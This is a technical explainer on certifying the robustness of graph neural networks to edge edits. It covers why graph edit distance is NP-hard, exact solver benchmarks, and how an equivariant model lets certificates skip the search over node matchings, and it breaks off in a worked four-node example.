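# Certifying the robustness of graph models without computing graph edit distance

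## Graphs, relabelling, edit distance and robustness certificates

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges, each joining two nodes. A molecule is a graph of atoms and bonds, and scientific papers form a graph with citations as edges. Graph neural networks are machine-learning models that take a graph as input and predict a class for each node or for the whole graph. Small changes to the input, such as a few added or deleted edges, can change the prediction. A robustness certificate is a proof that, for one particular input, no change up to a stated size alters the prediction.

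Such a proof needs a measure of how large a change to the graph is. The natural choice is graph edit distance (GED), the smallest total cost of edits that turn one graph into a relabelled copy of the other. Exact GED is NP-hard to compute, so an algorithm that is fast on all graphs is unlikely to exist. Certificates that cover every change of small edit distance still exist, because proving them does not require computing the distance between two graphs.

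### Adjacency matrices and relabelling

To store a graph with $n$ nodes, we number the nodes from 1 to $n$ and fill in an $n \times n$ adjacency matrix $A$, where $A_{ij}$ is 1 if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$, and 0 otherwise. For an undirected graph without self-loops, $A$ is symmetric and has zeros on its diagonal. A second matrix $X$ holds the nodes' attributes, with one row per node. In Cora, a citation network used as test data in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016), the nodes are 2,708 papers, and each row of $X$ has 1,433 entries that describe the words in a paper.

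The numbering of the nodes is arbitrary. Renumbering them means choosing a permutation matrix $P$, which has a single 1 in each row and column, and replacing $A$ with $PAP^{\top}$ and $X$ with $PX$. This relabelling changes the matrices but not the graph.

For two graphs on the same $n$ nodes with the labels held fixed, the edge-flip distance $d(A,A')$ is the number of node pairs that an edge joins in one graph but not in the other. Each undirected pair counts once here. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann, 2023) instead counts differing matrix entries, so each flipped edge counts twice in a symmetric matrix, and a budget of 10 allows five edge flips.

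Edge-flip distance is easy to compute, and it can be badly misleading. Take the path 1-2-3-4, with edges {1,2}, {2,3} and {3,4}, and rename its nodes so that the path runs 2-4-1-3. The edges are now {2,4}, {1,4} and {1,3}:

$$
A=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0&0\\1&0&1&0\\0&1&0&1\\0&0&1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad
PAP^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1&1\\0&0&0&1\\1&0&0&0\\1&1&0&0\end{pmatrix}.
$$

Four nodes form six pairs. Three of these pairs lost an edge and the other three gained one. The edge-flip distance between the two copies of the same path is therefore 6, the maximum for four nodes.

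### Graph edit distance

The remedy is to try every relabelling of the second graph and keep the best fit. For graphs with the same number of nodes, no attributes, and a cost of 1 for each inserted or deleted edge,

$$
\mathrm{GED}(A,A')=\min_{P}\; d\!\left(A,\,PA'P^{\top}\right),
$$

where $P$ runs over all $n!$ permutation matrices. Each $P$ is a node matching, a one-to-one pairing of the nodes of the two graphs. The formula agrees with the description in terms of edits: $k$ edge edits take $A$ to a matrix at edge-flip distance at most $k$, and that matrix has to be some relabelling of $A'$, so the cheapest course is to head for the relabelling of $A'$ that lies nearest.

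For the two copies of the path, the $P$ that undoes the renaming reduces the distance to 0. In the three-leaf star, node 2 has edges to 1, 3 and 4. Deleting {3,4} from the path and inserting {2,4} produces this star, so the edit distance between the two graphs is at most 2. It is exactly 2, because a single edit would change the number of edges, which is three in both graphs, and the graphs are not the same up to relabelling, since only the star has a node with three neighbours. With these labels fixed, counting edge flips therefore puts the path closer to the star (2) than to its own renamed copy (6).

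Schuchardt and colleagues prove that GED, the minimum edge-flip distance over relabellings, is the largest function that never exceeds the edge-flip distance and does not change when the second graph is relabelled. Any such function takes the same value on $A'$ and on all of its relabelled copies, so it cannot exceed the smallest of their edge-flip distances to $A$. Taking the minimum is therefore less arbitrary than it may look.

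The general definition of GED allows more kinds of edit. *New Techniques for Graph Edit Distance Computation* (Blumenthal, 2019) lists six: inserting, deleting or substituting a node, and the same three for an edge, where substitution changes the label of the node or edge. Each operation has a non-negative cost. An edit path is a sequence of operations that turns $G$ into a graph isomorphic to $H$, meaning identical to it up to relabelling, and GED is the minimum cost of any edit path. There are infinitely many edit paths, since a path can insert and delete the same edge any number of times, so algorithms use a second definition. A node map sends every node of $G$ either to a node of $H$ or to a dummy symbol that marks it as deleted, and any node of $H$ left over counts as inserted. The map determines which edges survive and therefore the total cost. There are finitely many node maps, and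 GED is the minimum cost over them. Blumenthal shows that the two definitions agree for arbitrary edit costs.

When two unlabelled graphs have the same number of nodes and all edits have unit cost, deleting one node and inserting another never gives a smaller distance than pairing the two. The edit distance is therefore the minimum of $d(A,PA'P^{\top})$ over permutation matrices $P$. If the nodes have binary attributes, the same $P$ must reorder both the adjacency and attribute matrices, and one minimises $d(A,PA'P^{\top})$ plus the number of entries in which $X$ and $PX'$ differ. A matching that aligns the edges perfectly may then be poor because it pairs nodes with different attributes.

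### Message passing

A graph model should give the same output for $A$ and $PAP^{\top}$. A generic network that takes the entries of $A$ as a list of numbers does not guarantee this. *P-Tensors* (2023) describes the usual design, in which the outputs of the inner layers are permuted in the same way as the nodes, and a last layer pools over the nodes so that the result does not depend on their order.

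The standard way to build those inner layers is message passing. Every node holds a vector of numbers, at first its row of $X$. In each layer the node collects the vectors of its neighbours, combines them into one, and updates its own vector with the result. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) fits at least eight earlier models into this scheme, each with its own message function, update function and readout. A version common in work on verification, which Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*, use, computes for each node $v$

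$$
h_v'=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(W_1h_v+W_2\,\mathrm{aggr}\{\!\{h_u : u\in N(v)\}\!\}+b\Big).
$$

Here $N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$, and the matrices $W_1, W_2$ and the vector $b$ are learned in training. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and aggr is a sum, a mean or an entrywise maximum. The double braces denote a multiset, an unordered collection that keeps repeated elements.

The graph convolutional network of Kipf and Welling is the model that most of the early certificates address. One layer of it is

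$$
H'=\sigma\!\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}HW\right),\qquad \tilde A=A+I.
$$

$H$ has one row per node and starts as $X$. Adding the identity matrix $I$ gives each node an edge to itself, so the sum includes the node's own vector. $\tilde D$ is the diagonal matrix of the row sums of $\tilde A$, $W$ is a trained weight matrix, and $\sigma$ is a function such as ReLU that acts on each entry separately. For a single node $i$, the layer divides each row $h_jW$ by $\sqrt{\tilde d_i\tilde d_j}$, sums the results over $i$ and its neighbours, and applies $\sigma$.

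Relabelling the nodes replaces $A$ with $PAP^{\top}$ and $H$ with $PH$ in this layer. Then $\tilde A$ becomes $P\tilde AP^{\top}$ and $\tilde D$ becomes $P\tilde DP^{\top}$. Every product $P^{\top}P$ in the formula cancels to the identity, leaving a single $P$ at the front. Since $\sigma$ works entry by entry, the output is $PH'$, which has the same rows as $H'$ in the new order. A model with this property is equivariant. If its output does not change under relabelling, it is invariant.

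*Convergence of Message-Passing Graph Neural Networks with Generic Aggregation* (Cordonnier, Keriven and colleagues, 2023) gives the full argument for general message passing. After a relabelling, the node that used to be $v$ has a new number but the same vector and the same multiset of neighbouring vectors. Sums, means and maxima depend only on the multiset, so the layer computes the same output vector for that node as before. The same reasoning applies to every layer. A readout that takes the sum, mean or maximum over all the nodes also depends only on a multiset, so its result is invariant.

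For example, if every node in the four-node graphs has the attribute 1 and $W=1$, one graph convolutional layer produces about 0.908 at the two ends of the path and 1.075 at the two middle nodes. In order of node number, the outputs are (0.908, 1.075, 1.075, 0.908) for the path 1-2-3-4 and (1.075, 0.908, 0.908, 1.075) for the path 2-4-1-3. The outputs add up to 3.966 in both cases. The star gives 1.311 at its centre and 0.854 at each leaf, which add up to 3.871.

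All this assumes that each node keeps its attributes when the graph is relabelled. Kipf and Welling used the identity matrix as $X$ in some of their timing runs, so each node's attribute was in effect its own number. The layers are still equivariant in the pair $(A,X)$, but a pipeline that relabels the graph and then uses a new identity matrix as $X$ changes the nodes' attributes as well as their labels, so the prediction can change.

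### Threat sets, margins and certificates

A robustness certificate is a guarantee against a particular threat set, the collection of changed inputs it covers. Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025), in *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*, define theirs by a set of "fragile" node pairs, the only ones an attacker may alter, a global budget for the total number of changed edges, and a local budget for the changes at any one node. If the fragile pairs are just the existing edges, the attacker can delete edges but not insert them. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, keep the edges fixed and let the attacker flip binary node attributes, within a budget for each node and an overall budget. The verifier in *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node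 and Edge Features* (2026) handles real-valued node attributes, each of which may change by at most some $\epsilon$. A prediction certified against these attribute changes may still fail if one edge is deleted.

For node classification, the threat set must also include changes elsewhere in the graph, because message passing means that an edit two steps away from a node can alter that node's predicted class. Zügner and Günnemann contrast this with image classification, where only changes to the image being classified need to be considered.

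Threat sets are finite when edits are discrete, but they grow quickly with the number of edits allowed. A graph with 20 nodes has 190 node pairs. Up to three edge flips with fixed labels give 1,143,326 graphs, which a computer can check one by one. Exactly ten flips give more than $10^{16}$ graphs.

Instead of checking them all, most methods look at the margin, the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. Write $c$ for the class that the model predicts on the unchanged graph $G$, $s_y$ for the score of class $y$, and $T$ for the threat set. The worst-case margin is

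$$
m^{*}=\min_{G'\in T}\Big(s_c(G')-\max_{y\neq c}s_y(G')\Big).
$$

If $m^{*}>0$, class $c$ wins on every graph in $T$, and a proof of that is a certificate. Any positive lower bound on $m^{*}$ is enough, so we don't need its exact value. For example, a method that proves the margin never falls below 0.3 certifies the prediction. If it can only prove that the margin never falls below −0.4, the true worst case might be 0.1, in which case the prediction is robust and the bound was too loose, or −0.2, in which case some graph in $T$ changes the class.

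A method is sound if every prediction it certifies is robust, and complete if it certifies every robust prediction. Liu and colleagues call a method exact if it is both. They contrast exact methods with those that replace the hard optimisation with an easier one whose worst case is at least as bad. These methods are sound but incomplete, so their outcome can be inconclusive. Lu and colleagues' fast partial solver looks for an attack and returns SAT if there is one, UNSAT if there is none (so the prediction is robust), and UNKNOWN if the search is inconclusive.

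So a prediction may still be robust when its certificate fails. Showing that it is not robust requires a graph in the threat set on which the class changes, and Zügner and Günnemann provide such graphs alongside their certificates. Liu and colleagues stress that a failed attack does not prove robustness, since the search may have missed a graph that changes the class. An incomplete method usually leaves some predictions neither certified nor successfully attacked.

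The certified radius of a prediction is the largest edit budget for which a method obtained a certificate. It can be smaller than the true radius, and often is when the method is incomplete. A certified prediction can also be wrong, because a model may give the same wrong answer for every graph within the budget. Certified accuracy therefore counts only the test predictions that are both correct and certified at a given budget.

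The attacker edits the model's input graph at test time, after training has fixed the weights. The certificates described here do not cover tampering with the training data, which would change the weights.

### Measuring a distance and bounding a model

Computing GED and certifying a model against edits within a GED budget are different problems, so the NP-hardness of GED does not by itself put a certificate out of reach. Computing GED means finding the distance between two given graphs, $A$ and $A'$. The unknown is the node matching, and no model is involved. Certification starts from one graph $A$, a model and a budget $k$, and the task is to find the smallest margin over all graphs $A'$ with $\mathrm{GED}(A,A')\le k$. The unknown is then the worst graph in a large set.

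Certifying robustness to all graphs within edit distance $k$ of $A$ does not require computing edit distance, because one can generate this set directly instead of testing whether given graphs belong to it. Flipping at most $k$ edges of $A$ at fixed labels and then relabelling the result in any way produces every graph within edit distance $k$ and no others. If the model is invariant, relabelling does not change the margin, so only the effect of the edge flips needs to be bounded.

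Lu and colleagues note that the remaining problem, deciding whether an attack exists within a budget, is NP-complete even when the node labels and the network are fixed. The difficulty comes from the number of edge combinations and the model's nonlinear layers. A sound lower bound on the margin can avoid this difficulty, but it leaves some answers inconclusive.

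## Why exact graph edit distance is hard to compute

Two graphs with 20 nodes each have 20! node matchings, about $2.4\times10^{18}$. A computer that scored a billion matchings per second would take 77 years to try them all. Even this many matchings would not make the problem hard if each pair of nodes had a fixed cost. Finding the lowest-cost matching would then be the linear assignment problem, which the Hungarian algorithm solves in time proportional to $n^3$ for graphs with $n$ nodes. Limmer and Kriege (2026), in *On the Complexity of Graph Edit Distance in Restricted Graph Classes*, point out that GED reduces to this problem when edge edits have zero cost. When edge edits have a nonzero cost, the cost of pairing two nodes depends on how the other nodes are paired, because every edge has two ends.

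### Edit distance as a quadratic assignment problem

Let $x_{ik}$ be 1 if a matching pairs node $i$ of $A$ with node $k$ of $A'$, and 0 otherwise. These are the entries of the permutation matrix $P$. An edge between $i$ and $j$ survives if an edge also joins their partners $k$ and $l$, which means that the product $A_{ij}A'_{kl}x_{ik}x_{jl}$ equals 1. The remaining edges of $A$ have to go, and the edges of $A'$ that no surviving edge accounts for have to come in. If the graphs have $m$ and $m'$ edges and each edge edit costs 1, then

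$$
\mathrm{GED}(A,A')=\min_{x}\Big(m+m'-\sum_{i,j,k,l}A_{ij}A'_{kl}\,x_{ik}x_{jl}\Big),
$$

where $x$ has exactly one 1 in each row and column. The sum counts each surviving edge twice, once in each direction, and that is the right number: a surviving edge saves one deletion and one insertion. Binary node attributes add a term $\sum_{i,k}c_{ik}x_{ik}$, where $c_{ik}$ is the number of attributes in which $i$ and $k$ differ. That term is linear, and by itself it would be the easy problem. The edge term multiplies two unknowns.

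Minimising such an expression over permutations is the quadratic assignment problem. Koopmans and Beckmann posed it in 1957 for assigning facilities to locations, where the cost for each pair of facilities is the flow between them times the distance between their locations. *A Quadratic Assignment Formulation of the Graph Edit Distance* (Bougleux, Brun and colleagues, 2018) explains that GED takes this form because what happens to an edge is determined by what happens to both of its end nodes. Conversely, *A Separator-based Algorithm for the Graph Edit Distance Problem* (Bülte, Mayer and Müller, 2026) turns any quadratic assignment problem with symmetric distances into a GED problem of the same size, provided that each pair of edges may have its own substitution cost.

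The two copies of the four-node path from the previous section, 1-2-3-4 and 2-4-1-3, show how the cost of pairing two nodes depends on the other pairs. Suppose node 1 of the first copy is paired with node 3 of the second, which is also an end. If the first copy's node 2 is then paired with the second copy's node 1, the remaining nodes can be paired in path order and the total cost is 0. If it is paired with node 4 instead, the total cost is 4 however the last two nodes are paired, so no fixed cost for pairing node 1 with node 3 is right in both cases.

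### The reduction from subgraph isomorphism

To prove that GED is hard, one has to show that a fast algorithm for it would also solve a problem already known to be hard. The quadratic formula alone is not enough, since some quadratic problems are easy. Blumenthal credits the standard proof to Zeng and colleagues, who started from subgraph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether a graph $H$ contains a copy of a graph $G$. This problem is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that can be checked in polynomial time.

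Let $G$ have $n_G$ nodes and $m_G$ edges, and $H$ have $n_H$ nodes and $m_H$ edges. If $G$ has more nodes or more edges than $H$, the answer is no. Otherwise, let every edit cost 1 and set

$$
b=(n_H-n_G)+(m_H-m_G).
$$

1. The edit distance is never below $b$. Each edit changes either the number of nodes or the number of edges, by at most one, and the two counts have to rise by $b$ in total.
2. If $H$ contains a copy of $G$, the edit distance is exactly $b$. Start from $G$ and insert the missing nodes and edges.
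3. If the edit distance is $b$, then $H$ contains a copy of $G$. An edit path of cost $b$ has room only for insertions, because a deletion would need an extra insertion to make up for it and a substitution costs 1 without changing either count. Insertions leave $G$ intact inside the final graph, which is $H$ up to relabelling.

An algorithm that computes GED can therefore solve subgraph isomorphism by checking whether the distance equals $b$. The problem remains hard with uniform edit costs, because the proof already uses them. The difficulty is in matching the nodes of $G$ to nodes of $H$, and equal costs don't make that easier. For the path and the star on four nodes, $b=0$ but the distance is 2, so the star does not contain the path.

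The edge count in $b$ works for ordinary subgraphs, where $H$ may have extra edges between the nodes of the copy, and Limmer and Kriege state the result for this case. Blumenthal states it for induced subgraphs, which allow no extra edges, and the third step then fails. For example, a three-node path is at distance $b=1$ from a triangle, but the triangle has no induced copy of the path.

The problem is no easier when both graphs have the same number of nodes. Let $G$ be a cycle through $n$ nodes and $H$ any graph with $n$ nodes and $m_H \ge n$ edges. The edit distance is $m_H-n$ exactly when $H$ has a Hamiltonian cycle, a closed tour that visits every node once. Deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, so, as Bülte and colleagues note, GED remains NP-hard when one of the two graphs is a cycle. It is also NP-hard when one graph is a path.

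### Approximation within a ratio

An $\alpha$-approximation algorithm runs in polynomial time and always returns an edit path that costs at most $\alpha$ times the true distance. Whether such an algorithm can exist depends on the edit costs and on one's assumptions.

With arbitrary costs, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate graph edit distance within a finite factor $\alpha$ unless P = NP. If deletions are free and insertions cost 1, the distance from $G$ to $H$ is 0 exactly when $G$ contains a copy of $H$. Since $\alpha\times 0=0$, an algorithm with any finite ratio would have to find a cost-free edit path whenever one exists, and so would solve subgraph isomorphism.

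Free deletions are unusual. Most applications use metric costs, which are symmetric, positive for every real change and satisfy the triangle inequality. Blumenthal shows that edit distance with metric costs has no polynomial-time approximation scheme unless P = NP. Such a scheme would get within a factor $1+\varepsilon$ of the optimum for every $\varepsilon>0$, in polynomial time for each fixed $\varepsilon$. The proof builds on a 1994 theorem by Lin about moving as few edges as possible to turn one graph into another with the same number of nodes and edges. Lin showed that for some constant $c>0$, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a factor $1+\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon<c$, unless P = NP. Moving an edge takes one deletion and one insertion, so for unlabelled graphs with uniform costs the edit distance is twice the minimum number of moves, and is equally hard to approximate. These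 results do not rule out a polynomial-time algorithm with a larger guaranteed factor, such as 10.

A further result rules out polynomial-time approximation of GED within any finite factor, even for uniform costs, unless graph isomorphism is in P. Graph isomorphism is the problem of deciding whether the edit distance between two graphs is 0. An algorithm with a finite ratio would return a cost of 0 for isomorphic graphs and a positive cost for all others, so it would also decide isomorphism. Nobody knows whether graph isomorphism has a polynomial-time algorithm. Blumenthal reports that the fastest known algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. The assumption that graph isomorphism is not in P is less secure than P ≠ NP, because graph isomorphism could be in P even if P ≠ NP. The argument also uses only pairs at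 distance 0, so it does not by itself rule out a useful ratio for graphs already known to differ. Polynomial-time upper and lower bounds on GED exist, but with no guaranteed ratio between them.

### Trees and labelled paths

Many hard graph problems become easy on trees. Subgraph isomorphism is one of them, so the reduction above proves nothing about the distance between two trees. Limmer and Kriege get around this with a different starting problem, the maximum common edge subgraph, which asks for the largest number of edges that two graphs can share. They charge 1 for inserting or deleting an edge and 2 for changing an edge's label, let node insertions and deletions be free, and forbid changes to node labels. Under these costs they prove that

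$$
\mathrm{GED}(G,H)=m_G+m_H-2\,\mathrm{MCES}(G,H),
$$

where MCES is the number of shared edges. For unlabelled graphs with equally many nodes, this is the quadratic formula again, with the surviving edges as the shared ones. Grohe, Rattan and Woeginger had shown in 2018 that finding the permutation that best aligns two adjacency matrices is NP-hard even for two trees. The formula carries their result over to GED. There are polynomial-time algorithms for "tree edit distance", but they solve other problems, such as the one on ordered trees.

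For paths, which are simpler still, the difficulty depends on labels. Grohe and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that computes the distance under these costs when one graph is an unlabelled path and the other is an unlabelled tree. Limmer and Kriege prove that with edge labels, GED is NP-hard even when both graphs are paths.

The proof starts from 3-Partition, the problem of deciding whether a list of $3m$ whole numbers that add up to $mA$, each between $A/4$ and $A/2$, splits into $m$ groups of three that each add up to $A$. For every number $a_i$, the first path has a run of $a_i$ edges with label 1, and an edge with label 2 joins each run to the next. The second path has $m$ runs of $A+2$ edges with label 1, joined by edges with label 3. Labels 2 and 3 each occur in only one path, so the two paths can share only edges with label 1. They can share all $mA$ such edges of the first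 path only if each of its runs fits whole inside a run of the second. Three runs that add up to $A$ fill a run of $A+2$ edges exactly, with the two spare edges as gaps between them. So the paths can share $mA$ edges if and only if the list splits as required. Both paths have $mA+3m-1$ edges, so the edit distance is $6m-2$ if the list splits and larger if it doesn't. 3-Partition stays NP-hard even when the numbers are small enough for the paths to have polynomial length.

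The proof depends on how much a label change adds to the distance. If it adds 2, changing an edge's label adds no less than deleting the edge and inserting another. If it added nothing, the labels would not matter and the polynomial-time algorithm would apply. Hardness doesn't require labels if the graphs may be disconnected, since Blumenthal shows that GED is NP-hard for unlabelled graphs that consist of separate paths.

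### A faster exponential algorithm

NP-hardness does not establish how fast the running time must grow. Bülte and colleagues cite a lower bound for general graphs that rules out $n^{o(n)}$ running time under the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP. If the hypothesis holds, trying all $n!$ matchings is close to the best any algorithm can do in the worst case.

Their own algorithm does better when one of the two graphs has small balanced separators. A separator is a set of nodes whose removal splits the graph into two parts with no edges between them, and it is balanced if neither part is too large. The algorithm removes such a set from $G$ and tries every way of placing its nodes in $H$. For each placement, it adds the cost of the edges between the separator and the remaining nodes to the node costs, then tries every way of dividing the remaining nodes of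 $H$ between the two parts of $G$. For each division, the matching of one part doesn't affect the cost of the other, so the algorithm solves the two smaller problems separately by the same method.

There are at most $2^n$ divisions at the first level and about $2^{n/2}$ at the next, and the product over all levels is $2^{n+n/2+n/4+\cdots}=4^n$. If the separators grow no faster than $n^{1-\delta}$ for some fixed $\delta>0$, the placements add little, and the running time is $(4+\varepsilon)^n$ times a polynomial, for any fixed $\varepsilon>0$. Planar graphs meet this condition, as do graphs of bounded treewidth, which measures how far a graph is from being a tree. Every graph in GEDLIB, the standard benchmark collection, has treewidth at most 8. For 20 nodes, $4^n$ is about $1.1\times10^{12}$, compared with $2.4\times10^{18}$ for $n!$, though the polynomial factor and $\varepsilon$ would increase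 the first figure. Bülte and colleagues give no running times, and they write that the algorithm needs more engineering before practical use.

### What exact solvers manage

The solvers used in practice have weaker worst-case guarantees but do well on many real graphs. One family uses A* search to build the matching one node at a time, always extending the partial matching with the lowest bound on its final cost. The other family uses integer linear programming. It replaces each product $x_{ik}x_{jl}$ with a new 0/1 variable and adds linear constraints so that the variable can be 1 only if both pairings are in place. A general-purpose solver first lets the variables take fractional values, which gives a lower bound on the distance, and then branches on them until it proves a matching optimal.

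*Enhancing Graph Edit Distance Computation* (D'Ascenzo, Meffert and colleagues, 2025) improves this second approach with a formulation called FORI. FORI gives the edges directions, so each edge variable also determines which endpoint maps to which, and this tightens the lower bounds. The paper compares FORI with A*-BMao, a leading search method, on pairs of molecules from two collections. It tests the pairs in groups of 45, with every edit cost set to 1 and a limit of ten minutes per pair.

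| Collection and nodes per graph | FORI, average time | FORI, unsolved | A*-BMao, unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS, 21–30 | 0.22 s | 0 | 1 |
| AIDS, 41–50 | 6.13 s | 0 | 44 |
| AIDS, 71–80 | 138.91 s | 4 | 36 |
| Mutagenicity, 21–30 | 0.41 s | 0 | 14 |
| Mutagenicity, 41–50 | 1.85 s | 0 | 45 |
| Mutagenicity, 91–100 | 31.77 s | 0 | 45 |

In a test that used the collections' own edit costs and added a set of proteins, FORI solved all but four of 810 pairs within the time limit, and it solved those four when given up to about nine hours. Earlier exact methods had regularly solved only benchmark pairs of graphs with up to about 20 nodes.

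This is consistent with NP-hardness, which concerns algorithms that must handle every input, not a particular pair of molecules. Molecules are sparse, and their atom and bond labels make most matchings clearly bad, so a solver can discard large groups of them early. Without these features, much smaller graphs are hard to match. D'Ascenzo and colleagues also matched random graphs of 30 nodes against random graphs of 10. The solver finished almost at once when both graphs had an average degree of 2, but reached the ten-minute limit when both had an average degree of 7. In a network of film actors with 89 nodes and 1,467 edges, it placed all six 30-node patterns in an average of 23 seconds, but none of the six 43-node patterns within the limit.

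The same solver placed seven of ten small patterns in the whole of Cora, and eight of ten in PubMed, a citation network with 19,717 nodes. These patterns came from the networks themselves and had at most 29 nodes. But to compare Cora with a full-size edited copy, with 5,278 edges on each side, FORI would need about 56 million edge variables.

### A small fixed budget

Often we only need to know whether the distance is at most some small $k$, so we can search over edits instead of matchings. For 20 nodes and up to three edge flips, there are 1,143,326 edited graphs, as counted in the previous section. A second graph with 20 nodes is within distance 3 exactly when it is isomorphic to one of them, so each edited graph needs an isomorphism test. At a thousand tests per second, the search takes 19 minutes. Comparing edge counts first rules out most of these graphs. If both graphs have 30 edges,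 the only candidates are the original and the graphs with one edge deleted and one inserted, which leaves $1+30\times160=4{,}801$ tests.

For a fixed edit budget $k$, the number of edited graphs grows polynomially in $n$, roughly as $n^{2k}$, and each isomorphism test takes at most quasi-polynomial time. The hardness proofs therefore use budgets that grow with the graphs, such as $m_H-n$ for the Hamiltonian cycle and $6m-2$ for the labelled paths.

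Because of the exponent $2k$, the method needs a lot of computation even for a few flips. On a graph with 20 nodes, five flips give $2.0\times10^9$ edited graphs. On 100 nodes, three flips give $2.0\times10^{10}$. On Cora, three flips give about $8.2\times10^{18}$, which is more than the number of matchings between two graphs of 20 nodes.

Solvers that search over matchings also benefit from a small budget, because they can drop a partial matching as soon as its cost must exceed $k$. D'Ascenzo, Meffert and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Graph Similarity Search through Integer Linear Programming*, measured the effect of the budget by searching for all molecules within a given distance of a query molecule. They first used quick-to-compute lower bounds to discard candidates, then passed the rest to FORI, with an added constraint that kept the cost within the budget. On the 2,000 AIDS molecules,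 a query took an average of 0.14 seconds at distance 1, 1.61 seconds at distance 10 and 98 seconds at distance 50. A*-BMao was faster up to distance 5, where it took 0.15 seconds and FORI took 0.48. At distance 10 A*-BMao took 61 seconds, and at distance 15 at least one of its ten queries ran for more than an hour.

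## How an equivariant model removes the search over node matchings

Certifying a prediction requires none of these solvers if the model treats all numberings of a graph's nodes alike. Schuchardt and colleagues prove this in a general setting that also covers rotated molecules and reordered point clouds. They first had to define robustness for inputs whose numbering is arbitrary.

### Three requirements for a distance

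Start with a distance $d$ that is easy to compute but depends on the labels, such as edge-flip distance. Schuchardt and colleagues look for a new distance $\hat d$ that meets three requirements:

1. Relabelling the second graph does not change it, so $\hat d(A,PA'P^{\top})=\hat d(A,A')$ for every permutation matrix $P$.
2. It never exceeds the original distance, so $\hat d(A,A')\le d(A,A')$.
3. It is the largest function that meets requirements 1 and 2.

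Requirement 1 is needed because a prediction can hardly count as robust if it changes when someone renumbers the nodes. A larger edge-flip budget would not solve this problem. Two copies of the four-node path, 1-2-3-4 and 2-4-1-3, are six flips apart, and up to six flips can turn the path into any graph on four nodes, including the star. A certificate at that budget would therefore force the model to give every four-node graph the same class. Requirement 2 keeps the distance small when the errors are small. For example, a graph with one wrong edge stays within distance 1 of the correct graph. Without requirement 3, a function that is zero everywhere would qualify.

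By the argument given for GED in the first section, the only function that meets all three is the minimum of $d(A,PA'P^{\top})$ over all permutation matrices $P$. Schuchardt and colleagues call it the action-induced distance, and GED is the case where $d$ is edge-flip distance. For point clouds, where $P$ ranges over reorderings, rotations and shifts, it is the registration distance, the distance left between two clouds after aligning them as well as possible. Both distances were already in use, and Schuchardt and colleagues contribute the argument that robustness should be defined in terms of them.

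We can describe the set of graphs within distance $k$ of $A$ without computing this NP-hard minimum. As the first section noted, these are the graphs that result from at most $k$ edge flips followed by any relabelling:

$$
\{B:\min_P d(A,PBP^{\top})\le k\}=\{P^{\top}A'P:\;d(A,A')\le k,\ P\text{ any permutation}\}.
$$

If $B$ is in the left-hand set, then $A'=PBP^{\top}$ is within $k$ flips of $A$ for some $P$. Since $B=P^{\top}A'P$, $B$ is also in the right-hand set. The same steps in reverse prove the converse.

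### Undoing the relabelling in the output

When a model outputs a list of node classes, renumbering the input graph's nodes should reorder the list. Comparing the two lists entry by entry would therefore make even a perfect model look fragile.

One could instead compare the lists after choosing the best reordering of the output, but that is too lenient. Suppose a model labels the nodes of the path (end, inner, inner, end), and after a small edit it returns (inner, end, end, inner). The two lists match after reordering, although every node has changed its label. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore reverse the particular relabelling that was applied to the input. In their definition, the prediction $f(A,X)$ is robust at budget $k$ with tolerance $\delta$ if

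$$
\max_{d((A,X),(A',X'))\le k}\;\max_{P}\; d_{\mathrm{out}}\Big(f(A,X),\,P^{-1}f(PA'P^{\top},PX')\Big)\le\delta .
$$

This property is called equivariant robustness. For node classes, $d_{\mathrm{out}}$ counts the nodes whose class changed, and $\delta=0$ means none did. For a single class per graph, $P^{-1}$ has no effect and $d_{\mathrm{out}}$ is 0 or 1. If $k=0$, the left-hand side measures how far the model is from equivariant at this input. If $P$ may only be the identity, the definition reduces to ordinary robustness at fixed labels. The definition refers to the symmetry of the task, not of the model, so one can ask whether any given model satisfies it.

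Certifying a single node $v$ requires reversing the relabelling before reading the entry for $v$. If the relabelling maps $v$ to $\pi(v)$, this is the same as reading entry $\pi(v)$ of the model's raw output.

### The proof

**Proposition.** If $f$ is equivariant, a prediction is equivariantly robust at budget $k$ if and only if it is robust at budget $k$ with fixed labels.

1. Take any edited graph $(A',X')$ within the budget and any relabelling $P$. Because $f$ is equivariant, $f(PA'P^{\top},PX')=P\,f(A',X')$.
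2. Apply $P^{-1}$ to both sides, which gives $P^{-1}f(PA'P^{\top},PX')=f(A',X')$.
3. Put this into the definition. The quantity to maximise becomes $d_{\mathrm{out}}(f(A,X),f(A',X'))$, which does not contain $P$.
4. The maximum over $P$ is now a maximum over $n!$ equal numbers, so it can go. What remains is the maximum over edits at fixed labels, and it is at most $\delta$ in both problems or in neither.

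Equivariant robustness implies robustness at fixed labels for any model, because the identity is one of the permitted relabellings. An attack that succeeds at fixed labels therefore also disproves equivariant robustness. Certificates depend on the converse, that robustness at fixed labels implies equivariant robustness, which requires the model to be equivariant.

Step 4 removes the search over matchings without any approximation. Schuchardt and colleagues contrast this with certificates that replace one-to-one matchings with soft ones, which can spread a node over several partners. Soft matchings make the set of perturbed inputs easier to search but also larger, which weakens the guarantee.

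### The proof on a four-node path

This example uses the path 1-2-3-4 and the graph convolutional layer from the first section, with $W=1$ and the attribute 1 at every node. A graph classifier adds up the four outputs and returns "chain" if the total exceeds 3.9 and "hub" otherwise. A node classifier uses the same layer and returns "end" for an output below 1.05 and "inner" otherwise. With fixed labels and a budget of one edge flip, there are seven graphs to check.

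| Edit | Total | Output at node 1 | Output at node 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3.966 | 0.908 | 1.075 |
| delete {1,2} | 3.966 | 1.000 | 0.908 |
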